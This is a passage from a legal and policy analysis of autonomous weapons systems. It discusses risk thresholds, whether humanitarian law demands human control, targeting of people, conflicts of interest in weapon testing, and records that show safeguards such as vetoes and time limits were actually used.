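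An army could also meet the limit by dividing up its operations. If it flies 100 independent missions that each carry a 1% risk, the chance of at least one wrongful match is 63%. A limit for a whole campaign would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which missions belong together. Lawyers already disagree about a similar question in proportionality. Several states, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, assess the military advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this only for a finite attack made up of related strikes, such as several on one air-defence system.

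The estimate may be too uncertain to compare with a limit. For the patrol near the town, 30 trials gave a range of about 2% to 26%. If the rule uses the best estimate, it treats an army that ran few trials the same as one that ran many. If it uses the top of the range, even a good weapon fails until the army has run hundreds of trials. The numerical limits in existing weapons law avoid this problem because they apply to things an inspector can count, such as submunitions.

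Probabilities also differ in how informative they are. The ICRC notes that predictions about complex swarms would have to rest on probability distributions, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. Artillery shells scatter too, so probability alone cannot be the objection. But a gunner chooses the point around which the shells scatter, and armies have measured the spread many times. With a swarm, the uncertainty includes which objects it will attack.

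Without a numerical threshold, though, two commanders with the same forecast can make opposite decisions and both claim reasonable certainty. The standard can also loosen during a long war without anyone changing a rule. IHL relies on other vague words too. Precautions have to be "feasible", for example, which means practicable given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Soldiers learn to apply such words through training and past cases, but few of those cases involve AWS.

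A numerical risk limit would work better as a ceiling than as a pass mark. Exceeding it would stop the plan, but the commander would still have to judge whether an attack within the limit is lawful. An armed force could set the limit for each kind of mission before anyone calculates the risk of a particular plan, which would make it harder to fit the limit to the plan. The same reasoning applies to control in general. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the level of human control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". For example, a commander who cannot achieve enough certainty in a town should not accept less certainty because towns are difficult.

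### Why require human control?

The two schools at the 2019 workshop disagreed about whether better technology could reduce the need for human control. The first argued that as weapons become more capable, users can give them more tasks and need less control during an attack. The second argued that IHL requires people to make judgments however capable the weapon becomes. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe the legal theories behind these positions. Under one theory, IHL regulates only effects, so armed forces may combine people and machines in any way that keeps the effects lawful. Under the other, IHL also requires people to make certain evaluations.

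The humanitarian argument for the effects-based reading is strong. The law exists to spare people, and frightened or tired crews make terrible mistakes, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the CCW expert group, the United States argued that using technology's opportunities can matter as much as minimizing its risks. If software made fewer mistakes than people, insisting on a human decision would kill more civilians.

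Supporters of this reading think engineers could translate legal tests into technical ones by programming indicators of a military objective, conditions for holding fire, and precautions such as warnings and self-destruction. If users could predict that the weapon would apply these tests accurately and as they intended, it could operate without supervision. Where the surroundings are too complex for that, a person would have to make up for the weapon's limits.

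For the second school, the law's wording matters as well as its purpose. The ICRC points out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, which can apply the law only through human beings, and that some duties expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person has to determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack. Better technology cannot remove the need for this second judgment, because somebody still has to decide whether to trust the technology. Some legal tests also contain words that are hard to measure, such as the rule against destroying civilian property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it.

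Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac quote a paper in which Russia gives its version of the humanitarian argument, saying that autonomous weapons reduce the risks that arise from an operator's mental state and from "ethical, religious or moral attitudes". The disagreement with the second school is deep, because that school wants people involved partly for their moral attitudes.

A third position, between these two, is that only humans are responsible for applying the law, but they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines when this makes unlawful harm less likely. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac cite papers by Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom as examples. This position leaves open how much a commander may rely on a machine before the commander's judgment becomes a formality. The expert group's principle that accountability cannot pass to machines does not settle this either, because it concerns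 who is accountable for a decision, not how that person must reach it.

Both schools nevertheless accept the same three types of measure for current weapons, and both expect users to foresee whether an attack could have unlawful effects. For example, an engineer of the first school would limit a drone to a short patrol over an empty valley because its software works reliably there, while a lawyer of the second would set the same limit because a commander can foresee what might happen and judge it. Their advice would diverge as the technology improved.

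| Measure | If only lawful effects matter | If the law demands human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Users can widen the area, duration and target types as error rates fall | Limits stay tight enough for a person to judge every possible strike |
| Controls on the environment | Users need them only where the weapon might harm civilians unlawfully | Users need them wherever changes could invalidate their judgment |
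| Supervision | Users can drop it once it no longer improves results | Users keep it wherever relevant facts could change after activation |

Some of that improvement has already happened. Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the limits of computer vision with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank. Software in 2020 could detect the smiles but not understand why people were smiling. AI models can now explain such pictures. This does not show that a small drone can recognize a soldier's intentions through smoke while an enemy tries to deceive it. But an assessor who justifies supervision only by what machines cannot perceive will have to revisit that reason with each new generation of software.

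A future drone might strike wrongly in 1 of every 1,000 attacks when it selects targets itself, and in 3 of every 1,000 when a crew selects them by remote control. On the effects-based reading, the rule of precautions might then even favour the autonomous mode. This is a serious argument against making people choose every target, but a weaker one against giving them a veto, because a supervisor who can only stop strikes cannot add a wrongful one. The main harm from an unnecessary veto is usually military, although in missile defence it could let through a missile that kills the people the system was meant to protect.

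An assessor can use the distinction without choosing between the schools, by recording the reason for each requirement. If a time limit exists only because the drone misidentifies trucks in the dark, a better sensor and new trials may justify a longer patrol. But if the limit exists because nobody can judge expected civilian harm six hours ahead, that reason still applies when the drone makes fewer errors.

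### Does "human control" add anything to the law?

States disagree about the same question in legal terms. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), another statement to the expert group, the United States started from the premise that IHL already applies to these weapons and wanted more work on how it applies. By March 2026, Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several other states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at that month's session.

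Türkiye gave the most detailed version of the sceptical view shortly before the group adopted its report in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, it did not understand the references to control and human judgment as setting legal standards beyond existing IHL or requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It took the word "must" in the text to reflect only duties that each state already had. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not accept that the wording reflected settled customary law.

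Other delegations attached more weight to the phrase. Greece called it "of paramount importance" that these weapons remain subject to human judgment and control, according to another UN transcript. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reports that an earlier revision of the draft had moved the phrase from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. This suggests that the drafters saw the phrase as more than a restatement of the law, but the move cannot settle what states are bound to do.

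"No new legal standard" can mean either that the law does not require human control or that it already does. The ICRC takes the second view of many of its proposed limits, which it thinks a rigorous legal review should already impose. It still wants a treaty because states disagree about which limits existing law contains, and because it thinks that law does not address all the humanitarian and ethical concerns. When a government says existing law is enough, it is therefore worth asking what the government thinks that law requires when, for example, the drone's link fails.

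Whether the law requires human control itself or only lawful effects matters most when a measure is missing but nothing has gone wrong. If a drone flies without a supervisor and destroys only a military radar, a lawyer who looks only at effects might find no violation. A lawyer who thinks the law required a person to be able to intervene could find one. A commander in a hurry will drop good practice first, so the assessor should record which measures the army's own lawyers regard as binding and which as good practice.

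### May such weapons target people?

The ICRC's proposed ban on AWS that target people has a legal basis as well as an ethical one. A soldier's protection can depend on behaviour that sensors may misread. States have no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, but Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one preparing to fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical care.

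Even a high recognition rate leaves a considerable risk. Suppose ten soldiers in an area are wounded or surrendering, and a weapon has a 95% chance of recognizing each one's protected status, independently of the others. If it encounters all ten, the chance that it attacks at least one is about 40%. With a 99% recognition rate, the chance is still almost 10%. The ICRC warns that large-scale use of weapons that cannot recognize surrender or injury could violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

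Artillery is only partly comparable to such weapons. A defender could point out that the law permits artillery even though nobody can surrender to a shell, and this has some force, especially when gunners fire at people they cannot see. But gunners choose a place and time using current information, and they must hold their fire if they learn that the soldiers there have surrendered. An AWS continues to search for people after its user's last judgment. It may also come close enough for surrender to be feasible, and then fail to recognize it.

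It is also unclear what a lawful target profile for a person would contain. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that some states would presume that anyone in a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a kill box, is a target. Some states also consider height, age, gait or assigned gender legitimate aids to identifying combatants. IHL does not expressly forbid such indicators, but the study concludes that they are arguably not enough on their own. A farmer who stays in the area to feed his animals might fit all of them. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that algorithmic bias could make errors more common for some groups than for others.

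The ethical objection would remain even if these errors disappeared. Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on extrajudicial executions, argued that letting machines determine when to use force against people reduces those people to objects, "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Boulanin and colleagues connect this concern with human agency, which includes the ability to show mercy that the law does not require, such as sparing a terrified young conscript. A weapon programmed to respect white flags would still lack this discretion.

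The strictest version of this view requires a person to reason about every use of force. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that this would generally rule out AWS wherever they endanger people or their property, possibly excepting their use against uninhabited military targets such as missiles, rockets and drones. The radar-hunting drone would be ruled out even over the empty desert, because the radar has a crew. People who hold the strict view can accept that a machine might make fewer errors than a soldier, since they object to how the decision is made.

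The most serious reply is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose a commander can attack a trench near a village with artillery, which would kill an expected four civilians, or with an AWS, which would kill an expected one. A ban would then lead to three more expected deaths, and those civilians have dignity too. But this comparison leaves out a remotely controlled drone, which might be just as precise while a person chooses each target. The argument is therefore strongest where jamming or speed makes remote control impossible, which is also where users have the least chance of correcting a mistake about who is in the trench.

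A second reply is military need. Boulanin and colleagues recognize that armed forces may feel ethically obliged to use AWS if doing so reduces the danger to their own troops. States may also fear giving up a weapon that their enemies keep, and the ICRC acknowledges that this fear has hampered the elimination of anti-personnel mines. But the ICRC considers bans most successful when states agree on them before anyone fields the weapon, as they did with blinding lasers. It also notes that states have banned several weapons for use against people while continuing to develop similar technology for use against objects.

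The dignity argument also has a problem of scope. Boulanin and colleagues note that it could apply to a human pilot who attacks someone because of a mobile phone signal. It could also apply to weapons aimed at objects with people inside. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit AWS that target people by design or in practice. The words "in practice" might cover the radar-hunting drone, which the ICRC's clause apparently would not.

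Public opinion does not resolve the dispute. The Martens Clause, a provision in several IHL treaties, protects people under "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch has argued that AWS without sufficient human control would violate it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac record the objections that government positions, expert views and survey results conflict, and that it is unclear whose conscience counts.

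Trials showing that a weapon reliably recognized surrender and injury in many different situations could weaken the legal objection to targeting people, but they cannot resolve the objection about agency. An assessor who rejects such a weapon should therefore state which objection the decision rests on, so that its developers know whether better evidence could change the result. On current evidence, the legal objection is enough to reject the weapon. A test with actors who raise their hands in daylight would provide little evidence of whether it could recognize wounded soldiers in a dark building, and users cannot list in advance all the ways in which people become protected.

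### Who decides, and on what proof?

The assessor usually works for the armed force that wants to carry out the attack. That force loses a mission if the assessor rejects the plan, whereas a wrong approval may harm people outside it. Legal reviews have the same conflict of interest, because each state reviews its own weapons.

There are still good reasons to keep the decision inside the armed forces. Officers know the weapon and the terrain, and an outside body could not approve every mission within an hour. Officers also have military reasons to find faults, and Boulanin and colleagues describe control over weapons as a fundamental part of military ethos. These motives help more with errors that hurt the user than with errors that harm only civilians on the other side.

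A tester with a stake in the outcome can mislead without falsifying any results. If a weapon has a true error rate of 10% and the test requires 20 trials without an error, its chance of passing is about 12%. If the testers run the series up to five times and report only a series that passes, the chance rises to about 48%. To prevent this, the armed force should fix the number of trials and the pass mark beforehand and give the assessor every result, including those from abandoned series. The assessor should not report to the commander who wants the weapon.

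Spreading decisions among several people lets them check one another but can dilute responsibility. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report the counterargument that military decisions already involve many people, and that this works if the chain of command makes clear who decides what. For the drone, one named person could be responsible for the traffic estimate, another for the trial results, and the commander for accepting the remaining risk.

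A legal review cannot replace that assessment. According to the ICRC, the reviewer considers a weapon's normal or expected circumstances of use. Approval of the drone for open desert is little evidence that it can be used lawfully in a valley where refugees arrived yesterday. The ICRC regards legal reviews as essential but not sufficient to address all the concerns about AWS.

Secrecy makes outside checks harder. An enemy who learns a target profile can build decoys or disguise a radar, so armed forces have a legitimate reason to keep the profile secret. Türkiye also put on record that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data. Testers can still learn a good deal without either, because independent staff with security clearance could present the weapon with objects of their own choosing and record which ones it matches. The unit could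 also give an inspector a sealed copy of the settings before launch, to be opened only after an incident, though the public would still have to trust the inspector.

Records made before the attack also matter for criminal responsibility. The first two conditions in SIPRI's 2021 study are foreseeing a weapon's effects and administering its operation. The third is that investigators can trace what happened back to the people involved. A court cannot convict a machine, and under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors generally have to prove a person's knowledge and intent. A commander who received only a reassuring summary may have had neither. If the file also contains the failed trials and the doubts that staff raised, the commander will find it harder to plead ignorance.

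The assessor also has to check whether a limit was used, not just whether it exists. Under the expert group's characterization, a weapon is within scope if it is capable of selecting and attacking targets on its own. For safeguards, capability should not be enough, because a weapon that can stop after an hour may still fly for six hours.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that someone used it |
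|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The manual describes a timer | The log shows a one-hour setting and a shutdown on time |
| Boundary | The drone turned back in trials | The flight record shows the approved boundary and the route |
| Exclusion zone | The authorities published a notice | Patrol records show ships that crews turned back |
| Veto | The screen has a veto button | Recordings show what supervisors checked and when they intervened |

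A record with no vetoes may mean that the weapon made no mistakes or that the supervisors missed them. Suppose trials found that 2% of matches were wrong, and a unit's supervisors let all of the first 200 matches go ahead. If the trial rate also held in combat and errors were independent, about four of those matches would have been wrong, and the chance that none were wrong would be less than 2%. The assessor should then review the recordings of all 200 strikes before accepting the veto as a working safeguard.
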